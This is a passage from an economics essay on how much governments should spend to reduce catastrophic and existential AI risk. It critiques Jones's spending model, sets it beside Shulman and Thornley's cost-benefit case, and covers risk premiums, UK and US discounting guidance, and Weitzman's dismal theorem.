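| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Value of a statistical life of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
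| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The baseline result is far above 1.8% mainly because effectiveness at the best level of spending is 0.275 instead of 0.01. More effective spending does not always justify a bigger budget. When spending a year's GDP would eliminate 80% of the removable risk, the best share falls to 12.5%, because a smaller budget then achieves most of the reduction.

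Jones also drew ten million sets of parameters at random from the ranges in the first table and found the best spending for each. The mean was 8.1% of GDP. In 65.1% of draws the best share was at least 1%, and in 33.1% it was zero. Spending nothing is best when, approximately,

(fraction that a year's GDP eliminates) × T × (willingness to pay) < 1,

where willingness to pay is the value of removing all the removable risk, in years of GDP. At baseline this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, it would be 0.3 and Jones's planner would spend nothing.

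Jones's slides from August 2025 have the same simulation results. The abstract of the book chapter version also repeats the working paper's main figures. Spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified if the risk arrives within two decades, and at least 1% in most of the cases considered. The only substantive change in the abstract is that the experts' risk estimate now covers the next "decade or two" instead of the next decade.

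### Ten years of costs

The percentages look too high for the risks beside them, because the model appears to mix two units of time. The first period lasts ten years, so y is ten years' income, and 15.8% of it is about 1.6 years' income. Jones counts all of that money when he calculates how much it reduces the risk. But he measures the value of life in years of consumption, which gives 180. A ten-year period requires measuring it in decades of consumption, which would give 18.

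By his own estimates, people would be willing to pay 1.2 years' income to remove the entire 1% risk, yet under the baseline plan they pay 1.6 years' income to remove a third of it.

The correction is easy to make, because the risk and the value of life enter the solution only as a product. Dividing the value of life by ten has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so each percentage for a ten-year period belongs to a risk ten times as large. Spending 8.3% of GDP a year is then best for a risk of 5%, 15.8% for a risk of 10%, and 23.2% for a risk of 20%. For a risk of 1% the best amount is zero, and it stays at zero until the risk passes about 2.4%. In the simulations, the share of draws with zero spending would rise from a third to roughly five sixths. The rough calculation would give 0.18% a year instead of 1.8%. (All of these are calculations from Jones's published equation and parameters,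 and he does not report them himself.)

Large budgets can still be justified after this correction, but a 1% risk is no longer enough to justify them. The survey medians of 5% and 10% would justify spending 8.3% and 15.8% of GDP a year, respectively, if the survey answers are right and the spending is as effective as Jones assumes.

### Doubt about the probability

Suppose one planner is sure that the risk is 1%, and another thinks it is equally likely to be zero or 2%. For any given plan, both get the same expected utility:

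u(c) + (1 − average of δ(x)) · βV

The expression is linear in the probability of extinction, so only the average probability matters, and uncertainty about it adds no risk premium. For example, an even chance of facing a 2% risk or no risk is equivalent to a 1% risk. Relative risk aversion of 2 produced a risk premium in the earlier coin toss, but it produces none here because there are only two outcomes after the first period, survival and extinction.

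The calculation should use the average risk under the plan, which can differ from the result of averaging each parameter separately. Suppose two cases are equally likely: the risk is 0.5% and spending can remove 80% of it, or the risk is 1.5% and spending can remove only 20%. The average risk is 1% and the average removable share is 50%, which suggests a removable risk of 0.5%. The true average is 0.35%, because spending removes a smaller share of the larger risk.

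Averaging the best plans is a different operation again, and it does not give the best plan for someone who is uncertain. If the risk is zero or 2% with equal chance, the best shares in the table are zero and 23.2%, which average 11.6%. But a planner who has to choose before knowing which is true should use the plan for a 1% risk, which is 15.8%. This is a calculation from Jones's table. (With the costs counted over ten years, the same shares belong to risks of zero, 20% and 10%.)

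The error can also go the other way. If the risk is equally likely to be zero or 0.4%, Jones's equation gives best shares of zero and 5.9%, which average 2.9%. But the best single plan is the one for the mean risk of 0.2%, which is to spend nothing. So the simulation mean of 8.1% is the average of the best shares for ten million planners who each know their own parameters, not the best share for one planner who knows none of them. The 33.1% is also not a probability that spending would be wasted.

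### Pricing a particular programme

Governments usually decide whether to fund a specific programme at a given price, rather than what share of GDP to spend. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider such a programme, a ten-year package of US measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that they expect to cost less than $400 billion. They assume that it would reduce by 0.1 percentage points the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people.

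Since five billion is at least five ninths of the world's population, the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average. The rest is ordinary regulatory arithmetic:

181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion

The $7 million is the lowest value of a statistical life that the US Department of Transportation used for 2021, and 7% was the highest discount rate in federal guidance. Shulman and Thornley also assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the benefit exceeds the cost even without counting anyone else. If the package cuts risk by 0.5 percentage points, which they think more realistic, the benefit is more than five times the cost.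 If the calculation also uses the standard value of a statistical life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is more than twenty times the cost.

Like Jones, Shulman and Thornley treat a global catastrophe as many individual deaths, value each with the same official figure, and reach their main conclusion without counting future generations. They leave out future generations deliberately, arguing that voters would reject the burdens that follow from treating the loss of all future people as overwhelmingly bad. They suggest that officials count only what citizens would willingly pay for the distant future. At $5 a year each, that would come to $1.65 billion a year, which they think would build extensive refuges for survivors.

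The two analyses make very different assumptions about how much spending reduces the risk. In Jones's baseline, spending a year of US GDP, about $31 trillion, lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume a reduction of 0.1 points for $400 billion, which is about thirty times as much per dollar. They defend this figure by saying that, if we imagined a great many worlds like ours, the package would surely avert a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Their whole result depends on this judgement. If the package lowered the risk by only 0.06 points, it would no longer pass a cost-benefit test on their cautious assumptions.

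The case is mainly for spending on biological defences, which account for about 94% of the $320 billion in costs that they itemise. AI safety and governance get up to $10 billion. By the same cautious calculation, that $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.0015 percentage points, or about 1 in 65,000. Officials don't need to settle how likely the catastrophe is before considering whether an AI programme would achieve at least that reduction.

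Adding up the separate benefits of such programmes can overstate their total, because one programme can make another less useful. In an example from Shulman and Thornley, a dangerous engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of ending civilisation, which makes a 1% risk. Safer research would halve the first probability, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, but once one is in place, the other would remove only 0.25.

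### Extinction as a sum of deaths

The economist Danial Lashkari discussed Jones's paper at a meeting in July 2025. In his slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, he praises the paper's boldness but questions most of its components. For example, he asks whether human extinction is the same thing as the death of every individual. The value of a statistical life comes from people's choices about small risks to themselves, often around 1 in 10,000, in situations where other people would live on.

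Extinction could be worse than the sum of individual deaths, because it also ends every project that would outlast the people working on it and prevents all later lives. Jones can account for the later lives by adding a term for the welfare of future generations. Counting just one future generation, as large as the present population, nearly doubles the baseline share. He accepts that setting the size of this term raises hard philosophical questions.

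US spending on asteroid defence suggests that society may value preventing extinction at less than the summed value of the individual lives saved. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, compares AI with asteroids, which could also kill everyone. She estimates that $3 billion of US spending on asteroid defence lowered the risk to Americans over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. This saves about 4,000 lives on average and costs $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones would use.

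The true cost per life is probably higher than that, because Chevalier's estimate of the risk includes asteroids that could destroy only a city, but the calculation assumes they would kill the entire US population. Counting only the asteroids that could end civilisation would raise the cost to about $1.2 million per life. More importantly, low spending may reflect politics more than values. Chevalier cites a survey in which 60% of Americans thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority and only 9% were against it. She suggests that voters cannot easily tell whether officials are spending enough on a very small risk. Judging this would be even harder with AI.

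Jones prefers a comparison with Covid-19. Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in reduced economic activity when they faced a 0.3% risk of death. Scaled proportionally, a 1% risk would justify giving up about 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year for ten years. Lashkari objects that Covid clearly killed individuals and that the costs of fighting it were well defined. Jones says there is little sense that 4% was the right amount.

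Lashkari suggests another comparison, climate change, where the US spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on prevention. Climate change has more predictable trends and more concrete catastrophes than AI, yet Jones's baseline share is at least thirteen times as high. This casts doubt on whether any government would spend so much. It is weaker evidence about whether a government should, since the US may be spending too little on climate as well.

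### What the money would buy

The effectiveness of safety spending is the weakest input in the model. Lashkari notes that even the nature of the investment is unclear, and nobody has measured how much any AI programme lowers the chance of extinction. Jones responds by trying a wide range of values, from spending that does nothing to spending that eliminates almost all the removable risk. This shows how much the answer depends on effectiveness, but it can't narrow the range.

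The range also excludes the possibility that spending makes matters worse, because risk in Jones's model can only fall as spending rises. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* asks how much risk a dollar removes, and fears that $100 billion a year could backfire. The commenter says that people who work on AI risk often accuse one another of increasing it.

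Some of the most important measures may not involve spending. The economist Joshua Gans writes in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI progress dramatically, which he thinks will not happen because AI is too valuable. Lashkari makes the related point that most proposals for reducing the danger also affect how fast AI develops, so safety spending and the pace of AI are not separate choices. Jones's earlier model lets the planner choose how long to use AI but has no safety spending, while the later one includes safety spending but takes income growth as given.

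Slowing down can cost much more than research. Suppose a slowdown lowers growth by half a percentage point a year for ten years, and the economy never catches up. At Jones's 1% discount rate, and with consumption otherwise level, a person with 40 years to live then loses about 1.4 years' consumption. This is more than the 1.2 years' income they would pay to remove the entire 1% risk. At a 2% risk, the slowdown would be worth it if it removed most of the danger.

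Jones's August slides, which he presented after Lashkari's discussion, leave open whether society should slow down, concentrate on narrow uses such as medical research, or tax AI chips to pay for safety work, and how to think about races between developers. In them he calls spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, "straightforward to justify", a more modest claim than 15.8%. In an article published by Stanford GSB (2026), his business school, he says he cannot give the exact number but that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

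The $100 billion figure is easier to defend than the model's percentages. At $10 million per life for 340 million Americans, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by at least 0.003 percentage points, or about 1 in 34,000. On Jones's baseline curve, $100 billion would achieve a smaller reduction than this, because the curve describes the effect of spending a whole year's GDP. But the first measures a government funds may be far more effective than the average, especially since Shulman and Thornley put current spending on catastrophic AI risk at less than $100 million a year. Finding out would require evidence about particular programmes, because neither Jones's curve nor the official value of life measures their effectiveness.

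### From the model to government

Andrew Leigh's lecture, which the Australian Treasury published in May 2026, brought this work to a policy audience. He reports that Jones's model supports spending 1% of GDP a year in some versions and above 8% in the "baseline selfish calibration". The 8% figure matches the simulation mean of 8.1%, but the baseline is 15.8%. Jones's own conclusion may have caused the confusion, because it attaches "more than 8%" to the baseline assumptions. Leigh concludes that extinction risk deserves serious attention even from people who give no weight to future generations, but he does not propose either share as a budget.

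Jones's model has a representative person who pays for safety and enjoys all the benefit. In reality, those who pay and those who benefit are mostly different people, and most of the lecture is about this problem, which the model leaves out. A country that lowers the risk protects everyone, but if it counts only its own citizens, it sees a small part of the gain, about 4% for the United States. Each government can therefore hope that another will pay. Firms earn much more from more capable systems than from safeguards that also protect their rivals. Politicians get little credit for preventing a disaster, and future generations have no vote.

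Whether a prevention measure is worth its cost can depend on international cooperation. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is worth only $646 billion to the United States, so it fails a cost-benefit test if the country pays alone but can pass if several countries share the cost. Chevalier is less hopeful about cooperation, because the countries that gain most from rapid AI growth could exploit other countries' restraint by speeding up.

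Leigh wants governments to ask how a new technology affects the hazard rate as well as jobs and growth. He also asks them to take prevention more seriously, keep AI's capabilities from running far ahead of safety, and cooperate across borders. He suggests that Australia excel in one area, such as cyber security, biosecurity or the evaluation of AI systems, instead of trying to do everything.

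## Adding a risk premium

Losses that leave survivors carry a risk premium, which can be several times the expected loss. Uncertainty about the probability of extinction added no such premium in the previous calculations.

### From expected utility to a premium

In the three-outcome example, consumption (C) is 1 with a probability of 94%, 0.9 with 5% and 0.1 with 1%. With relative risk aversion of 2, utility is −1/C, and the calculation has four steps.

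1. Convert each outcome into utility, which gives −1, −1.111 and −10.
2. Weight the utilities by their probabilities and add them up: −0.94 − 0.0556 − 0.1 = −1.0956.
3. Find the sure consumption that gives the same utility. It is 1/1.0956 = 0.913, so the certainty-equivalent loss is 8.7%.
4. Subtract the expected loss of 1.4%, which leaves a risk premium of 7.3 percentage points.

For any η other than 1, the first three steps combine into

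certainty-equivalent loss = 1 − (E[C^(1−η)])^(1/(1−η)),

where E stands for the probability-weighted average. With η = 1, the analyst averages the logarithms of consumption instead.

| Relative risk aversion | Certainty-equivalent loss | Risk premium (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 1.4 |
| 1.25 | 3.6% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 8.7% | 7.3 |
| 3 | 29.3% | 27.9 |
| 4 | 55.0% | 53.6 |

Nearly all of the premium comes from the 90% loss, which accounts for 94% of the fall in average utility at η = 2. The premium is therefore very sensitive to the exact size of that loss. If the worst outcome took 95% of consumption instead of 90%, the expected loss would rise only from 1.4% to 1.45%, but the certainty-equivalent loss would nearly double to 16.4%.

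A common textbook approximation puts the premium at about half of η times the variance of the loss. It works for small fluctuations but is far too low here, giving 0.8 points at η = 2, about a ninth of the true figure.

To judge a policy, the analyst runs the calculation with and without it. The earlier rule halves both probabilities at a cost of 0.5% of consumption. It is worth 0.7% of consumption on expected losses alone, but at η = 2 people would give up 4.4% of consumption in every outcome to have it. The premium can also change whether a policy is worth adopting. With a tail probability of 0.1%, the rule is not worth adopting on expected losses alone, but at η = 2 it is worth 0.7% of consumption, which is enough to justify it.

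### Rare disasters and the price of carbon

Economists developed premiums of this kind to explain financial markets. *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Barro, 2006) estimates the probability of disasters from the economic collapses of the two world wars and the Great Depression. It argues that fear of such events explains why shares have earned so much more than safe bonds. *Rare Disasters, Asset Prices, and Welfare Costs* (Barro, 2009) estimates that people would pay about 20% of GDP every year to eliminate such disasters, compared with about 1.5% to eliminate ordinary booms and recessions.

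The 20% includes the expected loss as well as the risk premium, so adding it to an expected loss would count that loss twice. It is also based on disasters that countries have experienced and whose size historians can measure. An AI modeller can use Barro's method but has no comparable history from which to take the numbers.

Climate economists ran into a problem that also applies to AI. In the standard utility function, η represents both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike unequal consumption between periods. If people in the future will be richer, a high η makes their losses count for less today. Oddly, raising η to reflect more aversion to risk can then make prevention look less valuable.

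The economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin separated the two attitudes. In their formula, welfare V combines today's consumption c with m, the certainty equivalent of future welfare V′:

V = [(1 − β)c^(1−1/ψ) + βm^(1−1/ψ)]^(1/(1−1/ψ))

m = (E[V′^(1−γ)])^(1/(1−γ))

Here γ measures risk aversion, ψ measures willingness to shift consumption over time, and β is the weight on the future. If γ equals 1/ψ, the formula reduces to the standard case.

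Suppose consumption is 1 today and will be 4 in the future, with a 10% chance that damage reduces future consumption to 3. The table shows the share of today's consumption that people would give up to remove this risk. Both periods have equal weight, and ψ stays at 1 in the last column.

| Risk aversion | Standard utility | Epstein–Zin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 3.7% |

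Daniel, Litterman and Wagner (2019), in *Declining CO2 price paths*, found the same contrast in a climate model. With standard utility, more risk aversion raises the discount rate and lowers the price a government should put on carbon dioxide. With Epstein–Zin preferences, more risk aversion raises that price, and the risk premium grows relative to expected damage. The best price starts high and falls over time, partly because the insurance that emission cuts provide becomes less valuable. The later *CO2 as a Risky Asset* (2024) keeps the preferences and the branching tree of possible futures, but uses newer estimates of what it costs to cut emissions.

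How much the carbon price rises depends on the climate damages the modeller assumes, so an AI analyst can use the direction of the effect but not its size. Even the direction needs care, because the odd result in the example arises when the victims are still richer after the loss than people are now. If the future loss instead took 90% of consumption and left people with 0.4, standard utility would make prevention worth about 20% of today's consumption at all three values of η.

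Nobody seems to have published a separate estimate of the risk premium for AI losses. Growiec and Prettner come closest, by estimating how much consumption a planner would give up to avoid the risk of extinction. Their estimates are of the total amount, so they don't show how much a risk premium would add.

### Catastrophe in a rich world

A premium depends on who suffers the loss and how well off they are at the time. For small losses,

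certainty-equivalent loss ≈ E[L] + Cov(u′(C), L) / E[u′(C)],

where L is the loss, u′(C) is the value of one more unit of consumption, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when losses tend to come at times when consumption is low. Fire insurance is worth more than the average claim because a fire leaves its victim poorer. A loss that happened only to lottery winners would have a negative premium.

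AI makes the sign of this covariance uncertain, because the systems that might cause a catastrophe might also make the world rich first. Suppose AI is equally likely to leave consumption at 1 or raise it to 5, and the overall chance of catastrophe is 1%. The table shows four versions of the catastrophe, all at η = 2. Amounts are percentages of today's consumption, and the certainty-equivalent loss is a fixed amount that people give up whatever happens.

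| Catastrophe | Expected loss | Certainty-equivalent loss | Premium (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world, from 1 to 0.1 | 0.9% | 14.8% | +13.9 |
| Rich world, from 5 to 4.1 | 0.9% | 0.08% | −0.8 |
| Rich world, from 5 to 0.5 | 4.5% | 3.3% | −1.2 |
| Rich world, from 5 to 0.1 | 4.9% | 15.9% | +11.0 |

The first two catastrophes destroy the same amount, but the certainty-equivalent loss is about 175 times as large for the one in the ordinary world. A fall in consumption from 5 to 4.1 would do little harm to people in the rich world. Half the time, a sure payment to avoid that loss would come from people with a consumption of 1, who need the money more.

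In the third row, a 90% loss in the rich world leaves people with half of what they have today, yet the premium is still slightly negative. It becomes large and positive only when the catastrophe wipes out the gains and most of today's consumption. So the analyst needs to know how much people have left after the catastrophe, and the percentage lost is a poor guide to that.

Which row fits AI depends on how the catastrophe happens. If a terrorist used an existing model to start a pandemic, the world would be about as rich as it is today, so a premium like the one in the first row would be appropriate. In Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, doom comes only after machines can do every valuable task better than people. The world might be rich by then, but the first such system could go wrong before it had made anyone rich, or the gains could go to a small minority. If nine people in ten still consumed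 what they do now, an average of 5 would greatly overstate the consumption of most people who bear the loss.

This argument is much weaker for lost lives than for lost consumption. With Jones's utility function at η = 2, a year of life is worth 6 units of utility today and 6.8 when people are five times as rich. The utility lost in a death therefore rises by 13%, while the utility lost with a unit of consumption falls by 96%. Measured in consumption, the value of a year of life rises from 6 to 170 times today's annual consumption. Extra wealth therefore raises the amount worth paying to prevent extinction. Growiec and Prettner find that when the hazard mounts over time, the planner would give up more consumption to avoid it if growth is faster, because more is at stake.

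The UK government already separates lives from money in this way. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) sets a discount rate of 1.5% for effects on health and life, instead of the standard 3.5%. The standard rate includes two percentage points because future people are expected to be richer. The Treasury leaves these out for health and life because an extra year of life does not lose its value as incomes rise. At these rates, preventing a death 30 years from now keeps 64% of its value, compared with 36% for preventing a financial loss.

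How far lives escape the discount for wealth depends on how fast the value of a statistical life rises with income, which is an empirical question. In a future with five times today's income, each unit of money would matter a twenty-fifth as much at η = 2. If the value of a statistical life rose only in proportion to income, it would be five times as high, and a death would count for a fifth of what it does today. An analyst who kept today's value of $14.2 million would make a bigger mistake, because a death would then count for one twenty-fifth of what it does today.

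### Counting the same risk twice

The most common objection to adding a risk premium is that the model may already include one. Jones's model of safety spending averages utilities, so it already includes the premium implied by the curvature of the utility function. In the three-outcome example, adding the 7.3 points to the certainty-equivalent loss of 8.7% would count the premium twice and give a meaningless total of 16%. Shulman and Thornley's calculation instead multiplies expected deaths by a fixed sum of money, so adding a premium would not double count. Analysts can usually tell whether a model already includes a premium by checking whether it averages utility or money.

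The discount rate can also include a risk premium, though less obviously. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for HM Treasury, describe two equivalent ways to allow for risk. Officials can convert each year's uncertain benefits into certainty equivalents and discount them at a risk-free rate, or they can keep the expected benefits and adjust the rate, but doing both counts the risk twice.

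They recommend a risk-free rate of 2% plus a standard risk premium of 1%, which gives a discount rate of 3%. The premium lowers the value of future benefits because most public projects, such as roads, pay off best when the economy is doing well. Projects that protect society against severe losses pay off best when the economy is doing badly. For these "social insurance" projects, they recommend a premium of −0.5%, which gives a rate of 1.5%. A benefit of £1 billion in 30 years' time is worth £412 million today at 3% and £640 million at 1.5%.

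The two ways of allowing for risk give the same answer only if officials choose the right adjustment to the discount rate, and a standard adjustment can be far too small for a tail loss. Over ten years, discounting at 1.5% instead of the risk-free 2% raises a benefit's value by about 5%. The certainty-equivalent calculation multiplied the value of the AI rule by about six, and matching that over ten years would take a discount rate of roughly −15%. In such a case, Freeman and Groom want officials to calculate the effect on welfare explicitly rather than use a standard rate. They recommend this for the largest and most complex projects, including those that could change the growth rate of the whole economy.

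### Risks that a government can spread

An older argument, from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind, is that governments should ignore risk because they can spread a project's gains and losses among so many taxpayers that nobody notices them.

A project that is equally likely to gain or lose $1 billion, split evenly among 100 million people, is a gamble of $10 each. For someone who consumes $50,000 a year, with η = 2, the risk premium is about a fifth of a cent. The premiums total $200,000, or 0.02% of the amount at stake. Spreading the risk over ten times as many people would reduce the total tenfold, because each person's premium is roughly proportional to the square of their share.

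The argument requires that the project's results are independent of the rest of the economy and that each taxpayer's share is small. It holds reasonably well for a government computer system that might not work, or for compensation to a few thousand people whom a faulty AI model has refused a loan. It fails for a catastrophe that takes 90% of everybody's consumption, because no unharmed taxpayers remain to share the loss. A country might share the losses from a national disaster with the rest of the world, but there is nobody outside a global disaster to share its losses.

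Freeman and Groom think the theorem is hard to support even for ordinary public projects. The standard consumption-based model gives a very low risk premium for these projects, and allowing for rare disasters raises it to between 0.3% and 0.5%. Freeman and Groom settled on 1% after also considering market evidence, guidance from other countries and a survey of specialists.

### Whose aversion to risk

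The premium depends more on η than on any other choice in this calculation, and economists choose η in two quite different ways.

Modellers can infer η, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, from markets. Barro's model matches the returns on shares and bonds when η is between 3 and 4, which gives a certainty-equivalent loss of 29% to 55% in the three-outcome example. Alternatively, they can treat η partly as an ethical choice about how much more a pound is worth to a poor person than to a rich one. Freeman and Groom judge that the UK evidence supports a value between 1 and 1.5, and recommend 1.25. At that value, a pound to someone with half another person's income gets 2.4 times the weight, and the loss in the example is 3.6%.

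Investors have never had a market for trading the risk of losing 90% of world consumption, though supporters of market data can say that it records choices people make with their own money. Share returns also compensate investors for taxes, trading costs and assets that are hard to sell. Freeman and Groom therefore treat the extra return on shares as an upper bound on what society should pay to avoid risk.

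The ethical approach has the advantage of consistency. At η = 3, halving someone's income makes each pound worth eight times as much to them. Few governments redistribute as if they believed that. A defender of the higher figure can answer that fear of ruin and dislike of inequality are separate attitudes, which is why modellers use Epstein–Zin preferences. This is a fair answer, but the modeller then has another parameter to justify.

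The choice of η can determine whether a rule is worth adopting. The AI rule that passed at η = 2 with a tail probability of 0.1% is worth only 0.4% of consumption at η = 1.25, less than it costs. An analyst who reports only one of these results has in effect made the policy choice for the minister. It would be more honest to report the value of η at which the rule breaks even, here between 1.25 and 2.

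### What official rules allow

The US rules have changed twice in three years. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues separate guidance for regulations (Circular A-4) and spending programmes (Circular A-94), and revised both in November 2023. Xie notes in *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* that the new A-4 set the default discount rate at 2% and recommended weighting effects by the incomes of the people affected. These weights rest on the same curved utility function as a risk premium. OMB's *Circular A-94* (2023) replaced a version from 1992.

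The OMB has since rescinded both revisions. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14192* (2025) directed the OMB to restore the 2003 A-4, which it did that February. OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) brought back the 1992 text in April. The OMB list of memoranda from July 2026 shows no later change to A-4, and only a routine update of the discount rates for A-94. The restored A-94 treats the expected value as the normal summary of an uncertain benefit. It discourages agencies from adjusting the discount rate for a project's special risks, but accepts that certainty equivalents may be possible in some cases. A US agency funding AI safety work could therefore present a certainty equivalent, with an explanation.

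Even if the OMB accepted a risk premium, an agency might still be unable to issue an AI regulation. The Trump administration's order also requires agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and it limits the total cost of new rules. A risk premium raises a rule's estimated benefit but not its cost, so it cannot help an agency stay under the limit. The order exempts regulations issued for national security, and this exemption might cover some rules on advanced AI.

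In the UK, the Treasury's February 2026 guidance includes a risk premium that lowers the value of preventing a catastrophe when it should raise it. The Treasury says its 1% for catastrophic risk includes a small amount for "systemic" risk, because the benefits of public projects usually rise and fall with national income. The same premium applies to a road and to a programme that pays off in a disaster. Freeman and Groom's 1.5% rate would correct this, but the Treasury is free to reject their advice.

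Their survey shows why officials might resist setting a separate premium for each project. Eleven of the 12 leading experts who responded favoured premiums that vary with a project's risk, but only three of the 12 government respondents did. Several people feared that departments would manipulate the classification, or that most analysts would find it too hard. Freeman and Groom add that Norway allowed such adjustments from 1999 but withdrew them after 2014, partly because sectors applied them inconsistently.

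They name pandemic preparedness and some counter-terrorism measures as examples of social insurance. An AI rule aimed at engineered pandemics would easily fit this category. If a rule were aimed at loss of control in a much richer economy, the department would have to show that the catastrophe would leave people poor before it could count the rule as social insurance.

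## When the worst outcomes dominate the answer

In the three-outcome example, the certainty-equivalent loss rises steeply as the rare loss approaches 100% of consumption. If the rare loss is 99% of consumption instead of 90%, the expected loss rises only from 1.40% to 1.49%, but with relative risk aversion (η) of 2, the certainty-equivalent loss rises from 8.7% to 49.9%. If the rare loss is 99.9%, the certainty-equivalent loss is 90.9%. The answer therefore depends on the difference between a 99% loss and a 99.9% loss, which nobody can distinguish for a catastrophe that has never happened.

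In his paper on catastrophic climate change, Weitzman showed that the problem extends well beyond one example. Under the assumptions of his "dismal theorem", an extra unit of future consumption has an infinite expected value, so cost-benefit analysis gives no usable answer.

### The theorem in steps

Let C be future consumption, with today's set to 1, and let Y be its logarithm. One more unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), which equals e^(−ηY). The amount that people would give up today for one extra unit in the future, delivered for certain, is

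E[M] = β · E[e^(−ηY)],

where β is the weight on the future.

1. Suppose first that Y has a normal distribution with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s. Then E[M] = β · e^(−ημ + η²s²/2), which is finite. But it grows very fast with s. If η is 2, μ is 0 and β is 1, it is 7.4 when s is 1, about 3,000 when s is 2 and about 66 million when s is 3.

2. Now suppose that nobody knows s, so the analyst has to estimate it from n past observations. The analyst starts with a prior belief proportional to s^(−k), which makes large values of s unlikely but rules none of them out. Combining this with the data and averaging over every possible s gives a Student-t distribution, whose density is proportional to [1 + (y − μ)²/(nv)]^(−(n+k)/2), where v is the variance in the data. It looks much like the normal curve in the middle, but its tails are heavier.

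3. To find E[M], the analyst multiplies e^(−ηy) by this density and adds up the results over every y. As y falls, the first factor grows exponentially, while the second shrinks only as a power of y. If n + k is 10 and η is 2, going from y = −20 to y = −40 makes the density about a thousand times smaller and the value of a unit about 2 × 10¹⁷ times larger. The sum therefore has no limit, and E[M] is infinite.

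No finite amount of data can remove the infinity, and neither can discounting, because any positive β times infinity is still infinity. People can never lose more than 100% of their consumption, so the infinity comes only from the unlimited value they put on what remains. This differs from a Pareto tail in money, where the average loss itself is infinite.

The result needs four assumptions:

- The analyst does not know how widely outcomes vary, and no prior knowledge rules out very large variation.
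- The data are finite.
- Relative risk aversion stays above zero however poor people become.
- Consumption can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

Weitzman's general proof holds for many distributions besides the normal. These include some in which the shocks have a limited range, because the limits widen with the scale of the shocks, which is unknown.

The fourth assumption is false. At y = −20, someone who now consumes $50,000 a year would be living on about a hundredth of a cent a year. People would have died long before that, so the infinity comes from conditions in which nobody could survive.

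### A floor at death

Weitzman deals with this by setting a level of consumption, D, at which people die, and giving death a utility of zero. With η = 2, utility above the floor is

U(C) = 1/D − 1/C, with D = 1/(1 + λ).

Here λ is the value of a statistical life in units of consumption. Jones's function, 7 − 1/c, is the same formula with λ = 6 and a floor at a seventh of today's consumption.

With this floor, losses of 90% and 99% in the three-outcome example both count as death. Average utility is 0.94 × 6 + 0.05 × 5.889 + 0.01 × 0 = 5.934. A sure consumption of 0.938 would give the same utility, so the certainty-equivalent loss is about 6.2% in both cases.

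Any floor above zero makes E[M] finite. The theorem describes what happens as λ grows without limit and the floor approaches zero. Weitzman argues that a floor removes the infinity but does not solve the underlying problem, because the answer then depends on the floor the analyst chooses. The table shows the certainty-equivalent loss in the three-outcome example for different floors.

| Value of life, λ | Floor, share of today's consumption | Rare loss of 90% | Rare loss of 99% | Rare loss of 100% |
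|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/7 | 6.2% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| 100 | 1/101 | 8.7% | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| 1,000 | 1/1,001 | 8.7% | 49.9% | 90.9% |
| No floor | 0 | 8.7% | 49.9% | 100% |

Part of this range comes from measuring consumption over different periods. A life is worth about 6 times what a person will consume over the rest of it, but 100 to 180 times what they consume in one year. An analyst can tell which multiple to use by checking whether the loss in the model lasts for a year or a lifetime.

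The rest of the range is harder to settle. Weitzman takes λ = 100 as a first approximation for an individual, but says the value for civilisation, or for life on Earth, is presumably much higher. With λ = 1,000, he calculates that people would give up 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe. By the same formula, they would give up 33% if λ were 100 and 2.9% if it were 6.

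Economic models of AI already differ even more widely. With η = 2, Growiec and Prettner value a year of life several thousand times as highly as Jones does.

### Extinction and outcomes worse than death

Extinction does not by itself produce the unbounded expected loss of the dismal theorem. In Jones's function it reduces utility from 6 to zero, so a 1% chance of it reduces expected utility by 0.06. However much experts disagree about the probability, the expected loss can't exceed 6, because the probability can't exceed 100% and the loss from extinction is fixed at 6. The large budgets in Jones's spending model come from an ordinary value of life and do not depend on a heavy tail.

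The problem returns if some outcomes are worse than death. Without the floor, Jones's function gives a utility of −93 after a 99% loss of consumption, a fall 16.5 times as large as the fall from 6 to zero. For poverty, such a low value is a fault in the function. But an AI catastrophe might leave people alive in lasting misery, under a regime they could neither change nor escape. A floor at death rules out such an outcome by assumption.

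A 0.1% chance of an outcome with a utility of −60 would reduce average utility by 0.066, slightly more than the 1% chance of extinction does. If outcomes ten times as bad were less than ten times as rare, and there were no limit to how bad they could get, the average would again be infinite. A modeller who includes such outcomes therefore needs a second floor on utility, at the worst outcome the model allows. The value of a statistical life cannot help to set this floor, because it concerns only the risk of death.

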